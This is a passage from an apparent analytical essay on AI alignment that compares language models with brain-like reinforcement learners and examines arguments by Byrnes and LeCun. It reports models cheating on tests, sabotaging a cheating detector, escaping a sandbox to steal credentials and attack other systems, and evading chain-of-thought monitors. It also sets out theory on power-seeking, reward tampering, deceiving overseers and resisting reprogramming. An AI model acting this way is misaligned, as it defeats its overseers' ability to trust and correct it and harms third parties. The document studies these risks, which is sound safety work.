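For motives, the second question is usually more important. Suppose a pretrained model faces a programming task it can't solve. It admits this 99.9% of the time and tampers with the tests 0.1% of the time. Developers then reward it for passing the tests, and the tampering rate rises to 90%. That is less than a thousandfold increase, so on a logarithmic scale the tampering still comes almost entirely from imitating people, even though RL made it the model's usual behavior. Human text contains plenty of cheating, so a model can learn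 to cheat from it and need only a little RL to do it regularly.

Byrnes describes later training as favouring some of the behaviour patterns from pretraining over others. He says we should be more concerned if developers scale up reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### Why the kind of reward matters

RLHF often includes a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, known as a KL penalty. If training fully optimises the reward minus this penalty, the result has a simple form:

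new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Two answers that earn the same reward keep the relative probability they had before training. If a cheating answer earns one point more than an honest one, its probability relative to the honest one rises by a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A cheating answer that started out 1,000 times rarer than the honest one would still be rare when β is 1, but about 22 times as common as the honest one when β is 0.1. Real training doesn't reach this ideal result, but the formula shows why a strong reward may fail to preserve the character of human text even when a mild one can.

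Byrnes sorts a pretrained model's behaviour into three kinds: nice behaviour that stays nice, nice behaviour that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and everything else, such as rudeness or nonsense. In his account, RLHF removes most of the third kind. Raters can't tell the first two apart, so both get the same reward and their ratio doesn't change. Sincere niceness is the more common of the two because the pretrained model imitates human text, in which people who are nice are usually sincere.

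Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards success regardless of how the model achieves it. Byrnes expects this to shift the balance towards treachery, and describes an "exchange rate" between gains in competence and losses in alignment. Better tests would reduce the loss for a given gain, but he doesn't know whether developers could ever eliminate it.

Byrnes's February 2026 post, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, cites three 2025 papers that play down RLVR's contribution to what language models can do. A commenter replied that developers are using more and more RL, so older papers may soon be out of date. The commenter is probably right, but this weakens only Byrnes's 99% figure. If RL now contributes more to what models can do, his worry about its effect on motives applies to more of today's models.

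### What happens when cheating pays

Researchers often call specification gaming "reward hacking" when a model cheats on its training tasks. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) tested whether this cheating spreads to other behaviour. The researchers taught a pretrained model some ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early so that it appears to have passed. They then used RL to train the model on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that it could pass with these cheats.

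The model learned to cheat and also misbehaved in ways the training had never rewarded. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about deceiving its developers in half of its answers. When asked to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary RLHF then made it behave well in chats, but not when it worked as an agent. These results fit the persona theory, since a character that cheats on tests may well be dishonest in other ways. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers had taught the model how to cheat.

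A larger experiment at Anthropic in 2026 avoided some of this artificiality. Researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production training environments where they knew it could cheat. In simulated hacking tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked third-party systems to get an answer key, in one case after describing the target as real. The model had never made an unauthorised attack in these tests before this training.

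The comparison is strong evidence that the training caused the change. But the researchers deliberately used flawed environments, so the experiment shows only what careless RL can do. The damage was also limited, since the model appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no sign that it had a goal of preserving itself or of getting reward beyond the current task. So it pursued reward ruthlessly, as Byrnes would expect, but didn't show the long-term hidden aims that he predicts for brain-like AGI. Unfortunately, it looked fairly normal in standard alignment tests.

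Released models cheat too. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent program. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass.

The model cheated so often that METR couldn't measure its time horizon properly. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded the attempts with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures robust, and notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats. METR didn't investigate whether RL caused the cheating, so the result is consistent with Byrnes's exchange rate but doesn't confirm it.

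### How long the reasoning will stay readable

Current models often write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before answering. Developers can read it, or have another model monitor it, to catch bad intentions before the model acts on them.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, which was that people could see it. OpenAI says it avoids training models against their chains of thought. If developers punished a model for writing "I will cheat", it might stop writing this and cheat anyway. METR therefore thinks more serious problems, such as systematic power-seeking, would probably have shown up as well. It also warns that it could become more worried if future models seem to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change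 its conclusions.)

This problem arose with GPT-6 Astra just over two months later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and has more control over what it writes there. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it controlled its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. It could also do badly on a test without getting caught when OpenAI told it to.

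These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI asked Astra to evade its monitors, so they show what the model can do, not what it normally tries to do. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text. It infers that Astra can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. That is somewhat reassuring, but the range of such tasks will grow if models get better at reasoning without writing it down. A model could also write down only the innocent-looking parts of a harmful plan. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Tomek Korbak of OpenAI as saying that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

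OpenAI mainly attributes the decline to Astra's greater intelligence. Astra also makes some use of recurrent depth, a design that lets a network do more computation before it writes each token, but OpenAI thinks this has had little effect so far. A model that used recurrent depth heavily could learn from human text and still do most of its reasoning in a form nobody can read.

Readable reasoning can also be misleading. Anthropic found that a monitor reading the chain of thought would have missed Claude Mythos 5 publishing its malicious software package, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the whole environment as simulated. When told that no outside observer would see its answer, Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit that its actions might have caused harm.

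Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini knew of an earlier study in which models explained their answers without mentioning a bias in the prompt that had influenced them. They weren't very concerned, partly because they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4. It is hard to be so unconcerned after the Mythos 5 case. Their estimate for the third step in the table depends on being able to trust what an agent writes about its plans.

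### Evidence that developers can limit the damage

Some results suggest that more RL doesn't have to worsen alignment. In its November 2025 study, Anthropic tested inoculation prompting by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the misalignment that spread to other behaviour fell by 75 to 90%. One explanation, based on the persona theory, is that a character who does something with permission has less reason to become dishonest in general.

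Anthropic also studied the biased reasoning that Mythos 5 had used to convince itself it was in a simulation. It found some cases in the model's RL training, but they didn't become more common as training went on. It also found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models, and that adding more alignment training environments to RL reduced it further on a new test. This suggests that RL doesn't always make models worse.

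OpenAI also reports several improvements in Astra. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, run without production safeguards, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. The flags are weaker evidence if the monitor that raises them relies on Astra's written reasoning, since that reasoning now reveals less. The 0% figure is better evidence because it measures what the model did, although Astra may have recognised the test.

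### Language models as such, or one way of training them?

The three advantages depend on imitation in different ways. A model's understanding of what people mean comes from human text and will probably last, because a model that understands instructions is also better at earning reward. Mythos 5 understood very well that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong. A model's willingness to act on such understanding depends much more on what developers reward after pretraining. Readable reasoning depends on the network's design, on whether developers train against the chain of thought, and on how much the model can do without writing anything down.

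The safety therefore comes mostly from one way of training language models, which combines a lot of imitation, fairly mild rewards and long reasoning in plain text. A system can move away from all three and still be a language model.

People disagree about how much of a model's human character would survive if developers kept training the model. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that a character learned from human text has no example of a kind superintelligence to follow, and that being rewarded for solving programming and maths problems is nothing like how people develop their values. One commenter replied that humans who became superintelligent would have no example to follow either. Another expected the motives that developers reinforce during training to persist, which would be good if they were sincere and bad if the model had only been acting.

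Byrnes thinks that either language models will keep relying on imitation and never reach superintelligence, or developers will make them pursue outcomes so effectively that they become ruthless by default. He imagines sealing millions of LLMs in a virtual world for thousands of years. He argues that to build up new science without help, they would have to choose which ideas to keep based on what achieves results, and the influence of human text would gradually fade. A commenter answered that people invented science while pursuing results, and their social instincts kept most of them from becoming ruthless. Perhaps a good enough imitator of people could also invent science without becoming ruthless.

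The commenter's answer is plausible, but it depends on the imitated instincts surviving training that selects for success. Anthropic's experiments show that even a modest amount of badly designed RL can sometimes override them, while its later results suggest that developers can protect them to some extent. Today's models are somewhere between Byrnes's two extremes, a possibility he leaves out.

This weakens one premise of the alarming inference, that successors will be harder to align than language models. The premise is most convincing if we compare a successor with a 2024 chatbot. But if a language model reached AGI, its developers would probably have trained it with far more RL, and it might have lost much of what made the chatbot safe. A successor that never learned from human text could still be harder to align, but by less than the comparison with a chatbot suggests.

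## Examine how a brain-like reinforcement learner could become misaligned

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be a model-based reinforcement learner, closer to MuZero than to a language model. His prediction that it would scheme depends on how it would learn what to want, since it would not get its goals from imitation.

### Where its aims would come from

Byrnes describes the system in *The technical alignment problem*, a post he last revised in January 2026. The system has a world model, a planner, a reward function that programmers write, and a *learned value function* that estimates how much reward a plan will bring.

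Byrnes bases this on the brain. According to *Two subsystems*, an earlier post in the same series, more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch. He thinks the reward comes mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, which make pain bad and eating good when you are hungry. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* calls his theory a "remarkable synthesis", but its author had held a related view since 2016 and so was already sympathetic to the idea.

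The planner needs a score for a plan before acting on it, and the reward arrives only afterwards. It therefore relies on the value function, which starts out random and improves with experience. Byrnes expects it to learn by something like temporal-difference learning, a standard method with this basic rule:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here *s* is the system's current situation, and V(s) is the reward it expects from then on. After one step, it gets reward *r* and reaches situation *s′*. The discount γ makes later reward count for less, and α determines how far one experience moves the estimate. The expression in brackets is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and what the system expected.

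For example, suppose a kitchen robot has loaded dirty plates into a dishwasher and values this state at V(s) = 2, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. It runs the machine and gets no reward yet, but it now has clean plates, which it already values at 6. Its new estimate for the loaded dishwasher is 2 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 6 − 2) = 3.7. Over many such updates, value spreads back from the reward to the states that reliably lead to it, and the planner starts to aim for those states.

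Watching people doesn't have this effect. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes imagines seeing a man in a queue. Most people would feel some urge to fit in, or some sympathy if he looked sad. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which an AI would lack unless somebody wrote them into its reward function.

### When the reward function is wrong

Suppose the robot gets 10 points when a camera sees no dirty plates. One day it stands at an open cupboard with some dirty plates, a situation it values at 1, and shuts them inside. It gets the 10 points and the task ends, so its new estimate for that situation is 1 + 0.5 × (10 + 0 − 1) = 5.5, which is higher than its estimate for the loaded dishwasher. More practice wouldn't fix this. If putting clean plates away also earns 10 points, the values settle at 9 for the loaded dishwasher and 10 for the cupboard, because hiding the plates earns the points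 one step sooner.

This is specification gaming, and Byrnes expects it to become a serious problem again because the system's aims would depend on what the code literally rewards. Language models usually understand what people mean, which has made the worry seem outdated. Byrnes agrees that a brain-like AGI would understand too, but it could understand an aim without adopting it. *The technical alignment problem* borrows a thought experiment from Scott Alexander, in which aliens prove that they created us and meant us to eat our children, and we understand what they intended but refuse to do it.

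People also tend to reward the wrong things for sensible reasons. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) points out that reward functions often mix what a person ultimately wants with their beliefs about how to get it. If the robot also earned points for loading the dishwasher, it might load and unload the same plates all day.

Byrnes gives curiosity as a more worrying example. A learner may need a reward for curiosity to become capable at all, but a sufficiently curious AGI might cover the Earth with computers to study the digits of π. He thinks programmers could turn curiosity off once the system was intelligent enough. But they might have to find the right moment by trial and error, on a system that could already be deceiving them.

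Programmers could replace the handwritten code with a network trained on examples of good and bad behaviour, as in RLHF. Byrnes replies that this works for language models because RLHF changes them only a little. Under stronger training, a model learns to produce text that the network wrongly scores highly, such as the word "bean" over and over, and becomes useless. He argues that a brain-like AGI would get all its competence from RL, so it would be helpless unless the training was strong enough to also make it exploit the network's mistakes. This difference between language models and brain-like AGI is real, but his prediction about brain-like AGI is untested. By his own account, today's RL algorithms do well in chess and fail in many other settings.

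### Why a small mistake could be dangerous

When a bad reward makes an agent behave in ways researchers don't like, they switch it off, change the reward and try again. An AI that learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing was therefore harmless. Byrnes expects this "usual agent debugging loop" to keep working, and to keep producing profitable AI, until a system can plan how to get around its programmers.

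He imagines an AGI whose goal is to cure cancer and which sees its programmer open her laptop. The planner considers letting her reprogram the AGI. The world model predicts that this makes a cure less likely, so the plan gets a bad score. The planner then considers tricking her, which gets a good score. An AGI can reach this result without a survival instinct, as long as it has a goal that it can achieve better if nobody reprograms it.

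*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2021) proves a mathematical version of this. In a simple case, an agent can either let people shut it down or stay on and choose one of three other outcomes. If we assign a different reward to each of the four outcomes at random, shutdown has the highest reward in a quarter of cases, and the best policy in the remaining cases is to stay on. The theorems extend this to more complicated environments with the right kind of symmetry. In these environments, for any set of rewards, at least half of the ways of shuffling them among the outcomes favour keeping more options open.

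The theorems assume an agent that behaves optimally in a finite world it fully understands. They also count all the shuffled rewards equally, whereas developers choose a reward for a reason. A 2022 sequel by Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour and extended the result to many other ways of making decisions. Together, these results are good evidence that power is useful for most aims, but they don't show which aims training will produce.

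Byrnes similarly thinks instrumental convergence comes mainly from preferences about how things turn out weeks, months or years later, because over that time an AI can use the money and influence it gains. An AI without any such preferences would be safer, but he expects it to accomplish little and lose out to a competitor's AI that had them.

### When the learned value function is wrong

A good reward function wouldn't be enough to align the learner, because the planner uses the value function's estimate of reward, which can differ from the actual reward. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch, Sharkey et al., 2022) reports that agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end often ran past it to the end of the level when it was somewhere else. Moving the coin in a small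 percentage of the training levels made the mistake much rarer.

The CoinRun agents had stopped learning by the time of the test. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to keep learning, so it would correct most such mistakes. Suppose an agent values the end of the level at 10, gets there and finds no coin. With a learning rate of α = 0.5, the estimate falls to 5, then to 2.5 on the next visit, and to about 0.6 after four visits. Byrnes says language-model researchers often overlook this kind of correction because they are used to training a system and then deploying it.

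He thinks goal misgeneralization still matters in two situations:

- *Irreversible acts.* If the system edits its own reward function, builds another AGI or sends a copy of itself out of the lab, a lower estimate afterwards comes too late.
- *Experiences it deliberately avoids.* Someone who doesn't want to become addicted may never try a drug, so they never learn how rewarding it is. A system could likewise avoid anything that would change its aims.

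It isn't always bad for an agent to miss the most rewarding plan. For a capable agent, that plan might be to take over the mechanism that delivers the reward, and we would rather it never learned how well this works. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent probably would learn it. They imagine a box that shows a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent can't tell from past experience whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It could find out by holding paper with a higher number in front of the camera. If its reward rose, the agent would have a reason to stop anyone from taking the paper away.

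Their argument assumes that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty, can think of such explanations at least as well as people can, and has no strong bias towards the one we intended. It also assumes that the agent would lose little by running the experiment, that tampering is possible, and that the agent could outwit people who tried to stop it. Byrnes's system might not satisfy these assumptions, because it pursues what it has learned to value, which may not include reward itself. If it had come to value people's welfare before it thought of tampering, it might refuse to tamper for the same reason that someone refuses heroin.

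Byrnes admits that this creates a dilemma. If the value function predicts reward perfectly, it will give tampering a high score, but if it doesn't, the system is by definition misaligned with its reward function. He concludes that designers should want the value function to match their intentions, even where this makes it worse at predicting reward.

### Rewards that punish getting caught

Most reward functions, including the ones developers use in RLHF, depend only on what a system does and what happens in the world. Byrnes calls these "behaviorist" because they don't depend on what the system is thinking. His July 2025 post *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* argues that they all eventually teach a capable learner to avoid getting caught, since a penalty for lying applies only to lies somebody notices.

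Suppose a lie earns 10 points if nobody notices and loses 20 if somebody does, and the overseers catch 90% of lies. A lie then loses 17 points on average, so a system that couldn't tell situations apart would learn to be honest. But a value function estimates the value of each situation separately. If the system can recognise the 10% of cases in which nobody would notice, its estimate for lying in those cases will move towards +10. Byrnes notes that MuZero could learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost turns blue, so RL can learn a rule with an exception.

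Overseers could also set traps by giving the system fake opportunities to misbehave. Byrnes recommends this as a check, but doesn't think it would change what the system wants. He compares the system to a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and suffered for it, but would still leave if the guards were dead and the front door was open.

One commenter objected that overseers don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the system can't systematically exploit their mistakes. The example supports this, because with those numbers lying is the better choice only if the system is more than two thirds sure that nobody will notice. If the penalty were 990 points, it would have to be more than 99% sure. The commenter also complained that Byrnes assumes the scheming AI has perfect abilities but the AIs helping the overseers have flaws.

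Byrnes rewrote part of the post in response, but kept the claim about what the system would want. He gives the example of a child who enjoys being high up on a play structure and so may want to go to outer space. He says it is easy to stop the child from going but very hard to stop the child from wanting to. Byrnes acknowledges, though, that a system that wants to escape but never gets a chance could still be useful. The commenter's point therefore matters a good deal for safety, although it depends on overseers staying ahead of the system as it improves.

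The same commenter argued that RL covers a limited period, so a plan to seize power would have to succeed within that period to earn any reward. Byrnes answered that people plan much further ahead than anything they have experienced; for example, his ten-year-old has a 30-year career plan. This is a fair reply for a brain-like system, but, as he accepts, it applies less clearly to today's RL.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

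Nobody can test these predictions on brain-like AGI, so the recent evidence comes from language models and mathematical models. Anthropic's experiments with RL on flawed tasks fit the first part of Byrnes's account, but not his prediction of long-term scheming. He could reply that the language models still get most of their abilities from imitation.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says that signs of motivations resembling reward-seeking are starting to appear. It warns against focusing on reward alone, because other similar motivations are about as plausible and carry different risks. Cheating on a single test may not reveal which motivation an agent has, because the agent might cheat in the same way whether it wants to get reward, pass the test or just finish the task.

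*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training would favour reasoning about reward over habits that happen to earn it. It suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Even if such reasoning is very rare at first, enough variety can make it dominate, and the variety required grows roughly as a power of the initial rarity. This makes sense because a habit that works in one task may fail in another, while working out what earns reward is useful in all of them. If the model is right, a brain-like AGI would be prone to reward-seeking, because it would have to learn from a very wide range of experience. But these are results about a set of equations, not measurements of a real system.

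### Aims that change, and supervisors that fall behind

A system that keeps learning could have good aims today and different ones next year. Byrnes imagines an AGI whose aim is to do what its user wants. At first it assumes the user has consistent wishes. Later it learns that people want contradictory things at different times, and it is no longer clear what its aim refers to. He warns that the AGI's aims could change in this way after seven years of scrupulously helpful work, perhaps because it read a philosophy book.

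The system would resist changes to some of its aims. If it wants to obey the law, it will probably also want to keep wanting this, because otherwise it might break the law later. The same tendency would protect bad aims. At the start of training, the system's aims are random, but it is too incompetent to interfere with its own learning. By the time it can interfere, it must already have learned to accept correction. Byrnes describes the period in between, when safety stops depending on the system's incompetence and starts depending on its acceptance of correction, as a "terrifying handoff".

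In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues against relying on a weaker, trusted AI to supervise a stronger one. He doesn't know how to make even a weak brain-like AGI trustworthy, and he thinks language models are safe enough but not competent enough to make much difference. He adds that a supervisor would have to learn the stronger system's new ideas to judge them, and that those ideas might change the supervisor's own aims.

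Byrnes's most practical objection is that spot-checking the stronger AI's decisions could take almost as much work as redoing the whole project. If the AI has spent six months working out a strategy for a start-up, a supervisor that looks at one decision in a thousand can't tell whether that decision is sensible without knowing what the AI learned in those six months.

This argument is strong against occasional checks but weaker against a supervisor that follows the project from the beginning. Such a supervisor would take more resources, though, and its own aims could still change. The commenter who defended imperfect overseers suggested starting with a trustworthy human and using each aligned assistant to help oversee the next. Byrnes admitted that this answered what he had originally written, but he still doubts that each assistant would stay aligned while supervising something more capable.

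### The argument for a ruthless default

Byrnes combines these ideas into one argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). By "ruthless sociopath" he means an AI that would lie, cheat and steal whenever doing so benefited it, without caring whether anyone lived or died.

1. Something must explain how a superintelligence finds actions that work.
2. There are only two explanations that work in practice. Either the AI imitates people, or it chooses actions for their consequences.
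3. Imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know.
4. So a superintelligence would have to choose actions for their consequences.
5. Such an AI is ruthless unless its designers do something special to prevent it, and nobody yet knows what.

In the fifth and most important step, Byrnes says RL and planning algorithms tend to turn a mild aim into an extreme one. For example, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", and "it's good if the human is happy" becomes a search for whatever makes happiness most probable, which might include drugging the person by force.

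Several commenters questioned the second step. One asked why there should be only two routes and suggested others, such as having a model think for a long time, then training it on its best well-behaved answers. Byrnes replied that mistakes would build up over many rounds, and that he would probably have heard of any other promising general approach. His second point is weak, because he also argues that researchers have overlooked the brain's learning method for decades. He could answer that this method still belongs to a known family, model-based RL, but his list of two would still be a reasonable guess rather than a proof.

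The best objection to the fifth step is that AI judges might select for kindness if they get smarter along with the system, as human evolution did. People became kind partly because others could tell who was a good ally. The commenter who raised this objection added that pretending to care about friends while exploiting them would fail badly in the long run.

Byrnes answers that a ruthless agent can copy a kind agent whenever kindness helps, so it never has to do worse. He says people find lying draining for emotional reasons, but that it isn't intellectually difficult, since we easily keep track of both a television plot and the lives of its actors. He thinks evolution produced real kindness because it couldn't build a ruthless drive for grandchildren into the brain, and because people aren't very good long-term planners anyway.

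Byrnes shows that rewards based on behaviour don't favour kindness over a perfect imitation of it, but not that training would reach the perfect imitation first. A clumsy schemer gets caught, and a system that became kind early on might have no reason to change. The outcome would depend on how well the system could deceive its judges at each stage of training. Byrnes gives reasons to expect training to produce a deceptive system, but not enough to make kindness as unlikely as he suggests.

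Another commenter pointed out that the planner pursues the system's learned concepts, which could include loyalty or keeping promises. A planner that exploited errors in its own concepts would often fail in the real world, so developers will have to fix this problem to build a capable AI. Perhaps the same techniques would make loyalty robust. This idea is promising, but errors about values are not always exposed the way errors about facts are. If the system is wrong about how a bridge carries weight, the bridge falls down, but being wrong about what loyalty means need not cause any failure that the system would notice or care about.

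A commenter who was optimistic about language models put the chance of "nice AIs" above 50% if developers kept training a model's character as it learned. Byrnes replied that such training works because, in human text, people who promise to be honest usually are. He expects it to become less effective as the model moves away from that text. The commenter's optimism would be harder to justify for a system that had never learned from human text.

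Byrnes also said he would "definitely" feel confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and got a capable AI that wasn't psychopathic. He would probably feel confused if a company did so much reinforcement learning that the model's written reasoning no longer resembled any language, and the model still wasn't psychopathic. Neither result would necessarily change his mind, but both are useful tests because a company could try to build these systems before anyone has worked out how the cortex learns.

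### Why Byrnes thinks the problem can be solved

Humans are a counterexample to the claim that brain-like learners are ruthless by default, and Byrnes takes them as evidence that a solution "probably exists". He thinks the brain's reward system isn't behaviorist, because it responds partly to what a person is thinking. He also thinks the genome specifies compassion and respect for norms in the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. Programmers might be able to write something similar.

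Byrnes says "probably" because a kind adult may also need a human body, a human community and a childhood at human speed, none of which would be practical for an AI. A commenter on the July 2025 post also asked why a system couldn't learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity too, and Byrnes partly agreed. He believes that curiosity, a reward that depends on what the system is thinking, makes alignment harder. So a reward function may need to take thoughts into account, but doing that wouldn't be enough to align the system.

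These hopes make him less pessimistic about solving alignment than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes attributes the difference to three issues.

Evolution selected for offspring, which produced innate drives such as hunger and sexual desire. Those drives then shaped what people want over a lifetime. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky expects AI training to have the same two stages, one that produces the drives and one in which the drives shape what the AI wants, and either can go wrong. Byrnes expects programmers to write the drives directly, as the reward function, which leaves only the second stage. This is an advantage only if programmers know what reward function to write, and Byrnes says nobody knows that.

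**Whether an AI can care about more than outcomes.** A person choosing what to do may care about being a good friend as well as about the final result. Byrnes thinks a superintelligence could have such a mixture of preferences, and that the mixture could make it less dangerous. He considers three reasons to expect otherwise:

- AIs that care only about outcomes might outcompete the rest. Byrnes expects the first superintelligence to be able to prevent any rivals from appearing, even with mixed preferences.
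- An AI that reflected on its preferences might discard the ones that didn't concern outcomes. He thinks this is probably wrong, though he isn't sure.
- Training might favour whatever gets the most reward. He takes this seriously for behaviorist rewards and hopes that other kinds would avoid it.

A commenter said Byrnes had misread Yudkowsky, who may never have claimed that an AI would care only about the future. The commenter also raised a better argument against mixed preferences. An AI unwilling to commit murder might build a successor without that scruple, just as someone disgusted by insects may happily let someone else pick them up.

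Byrnes replied that some aims would carry over to an AI's successors. An AI that wanted a person to end up with power might imprison them somewhere safe while it gathered power on their behalf. It couldn't do this if it wanted them to have power continuously, and it would want its successors to respect the same condition. The commenter agreed that such an aim would survive but still counted it as an aim about consequences, so the disagreement is largely about terminology. The aim matters for safety because it rules out a temporary seizure of power, but Byrnes offers it only as a toy example and doesn't give a reward function that would produce it.

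If an AI is going to decide the future by itself, a small error in its values could be disastrous. Byrnes thinks it might instead hand its power to a person or an institution, or defer to the results of a long period of human reflection. Its designers then wouldn't have to specify a good future in detail. They would still have to make the AI want to give up power, and he acknowledges that the result could still be a permanent dictatorship. But this is easier than giving the AI a complete theory of what is good, which gives him a reason to keep working on a problem he believes nobody has solved.

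## Test the safety plans offered for successor systems

LeCun expects a machine much like Byrnes's brain-like AGI, but argues that its design would make it easier to control than a language model. His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion, according to Brown University, so he now has the means to try building one.

### How LeCun's design chooses an action

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a system that plans before it acts, which he later called objective-driven AI. It works in a loop:

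1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world from the system's sensors.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model predicts the state that would follow each action.
4. A cost module gives each predicted state a number for how bad it is, and adds the numbers up.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until it finds no further improvement.
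6. The system carries out the first action or first few, looks at the result and plans again.

Engineers have long controlled machines this way, using a method called model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, the system learns its world model and part of its cost function.

The cost has two parts. Programmers write the *intrinsic cost*, which the system can't change. The *critic* is a trained network that estimates how much intrinsic cost will come later, much like the value function in Byrnes's account. If we add guardrails as strict limits, the system has to solve this problem:

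minimise C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T)

with s_(t+1) = Pred(s_t, a_t)

subject to g_j(s_t) ≤ 0 for every guardrail j and every step t

Here s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the action, Pred is the world model and C is the cost. The number g_j is positive when a state breaks guardrail j.

Suppose a household robot has to carry a kitchen knife to the sink while a child plays on the floor. Its objective is to minimise the number of seconds this takes, and its guardrail is to stay at least one metre from people while it holds a blade. The last two columns compare a strict limit with a penalty of 20 points for each metre the robot is too close.

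| Plan | Time | Closest predicted distance | Cost with a strict limit | Cost with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight across | 10 s | 0.4 m | Forbidden | 22 |
| Go round the table | 25 s | 1.2 m | 25 | 25 |
| Wait for the child to leave | 60 s | 3 m | 60 | 60 |

The robot goes round the table under the strict limit, but under the penalty it carries the knife past the child, because saving 15 seconds gains it more than the 12 points it loses. It would go round the table only if the penalty were above 25 points a metre.

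The 2022 paper uses penalties, as does Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), which counts breaking a hard-coded behavioural constraint as one kind of "discomfort" within the intrinsic cost. A large enough penalty works like a strict limit, but somebody has to choose its size, and they have many chances to get it wrong when the cost has dozens of terms.

### Why he expects it to be easier to control

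Developers make language models safe largely by fine-tuning, which is further training on good answers or people's ratings. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun complains that fine-tuning can cover common questions but always misses many rarer ones, on which an impressive model may suddenly talk nonsense. He was talking about competence, but the complaint also applies to safety. A guardrail inside the planner would check every plan, including plans for situations nobody had foreseen.

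LeCun has repeated this argument for years. The slides for his Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), call for systems that are safe "By design, not by fine-tuning", and he used nearly the same words in a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*

The 2022 paper gives further reasons. Writing an objective is easier than programming every behaviour, and a system with an objective can adapt when conditions change. A planner can also use its world model to predict that a plan is dangerous, whereas a system without one may have to try the plan to find out. If the intrinsic cost is fixed, the system can't gradually drift into bad behaviour by changing it.

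These are real advantages. In LeCun's design, a prediction of harm would directly affect which action the system chooses. But a planner that mistook a real environment for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did, would predict no harm, so its guardrail would allow the action.

LeCun also doubts that smarter machines would want to take over. He told Shaastra (*The future of AI is not LLMs*, 2024) that the smartest people aren't usually the ones in charge, and he told Manyika that "we will still be their boss", even when AI systems are better researchers than we are. This is a weak argument. Clever people don't take over partly because others are nearly as clever and can stop them. An AI might also seek power without any wish to dominate, since power is useful for most other aims.

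### Where the guardrails wouldn't reach

The 2022 design contains some gaps that matter for LeCun's claim.

Planning is slow, and the system can plan only one complex task at a time. The paper therefore proposes that it train a *policy module* to copy its best plans, so that it can act by reflex. A reflex uses neither the world model nor the cost module. If a robot learned to carry knives across an empty kitchen, its reflex might be wrong when a child was there. Any safety in the reflex would come from training on examples, which is what LeCun dislikes about fine-tuning. A quick guardrail check before each reflex would help, but it would slow the system somewhat.

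The *configurator*, a module that prepares the others for each task, also sets the weight of each term in the intrinsic cost. So even a term that nobody can rewrite could have almost no effect if the configurator gave it a tiny weight. Meta AI listed the training of the configurator and the critic among the parts still to be worked out.

Finally, the world model predicts only a limited number of steps ahead. The critic, a trained network that can be wrong, estimates everything after that. A short horizon suits a guardrail against stepping too close to a child, but not one against slowly gaining influence over a company.

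These problems might all be fixable, and LeCun never presented his position paper as a finished blueprint. But "by design" is a strong claim when so much of the system's behaviour depends on parts that nobody yet knows how to train.

### Byrnes's objections to the intrinsic cost

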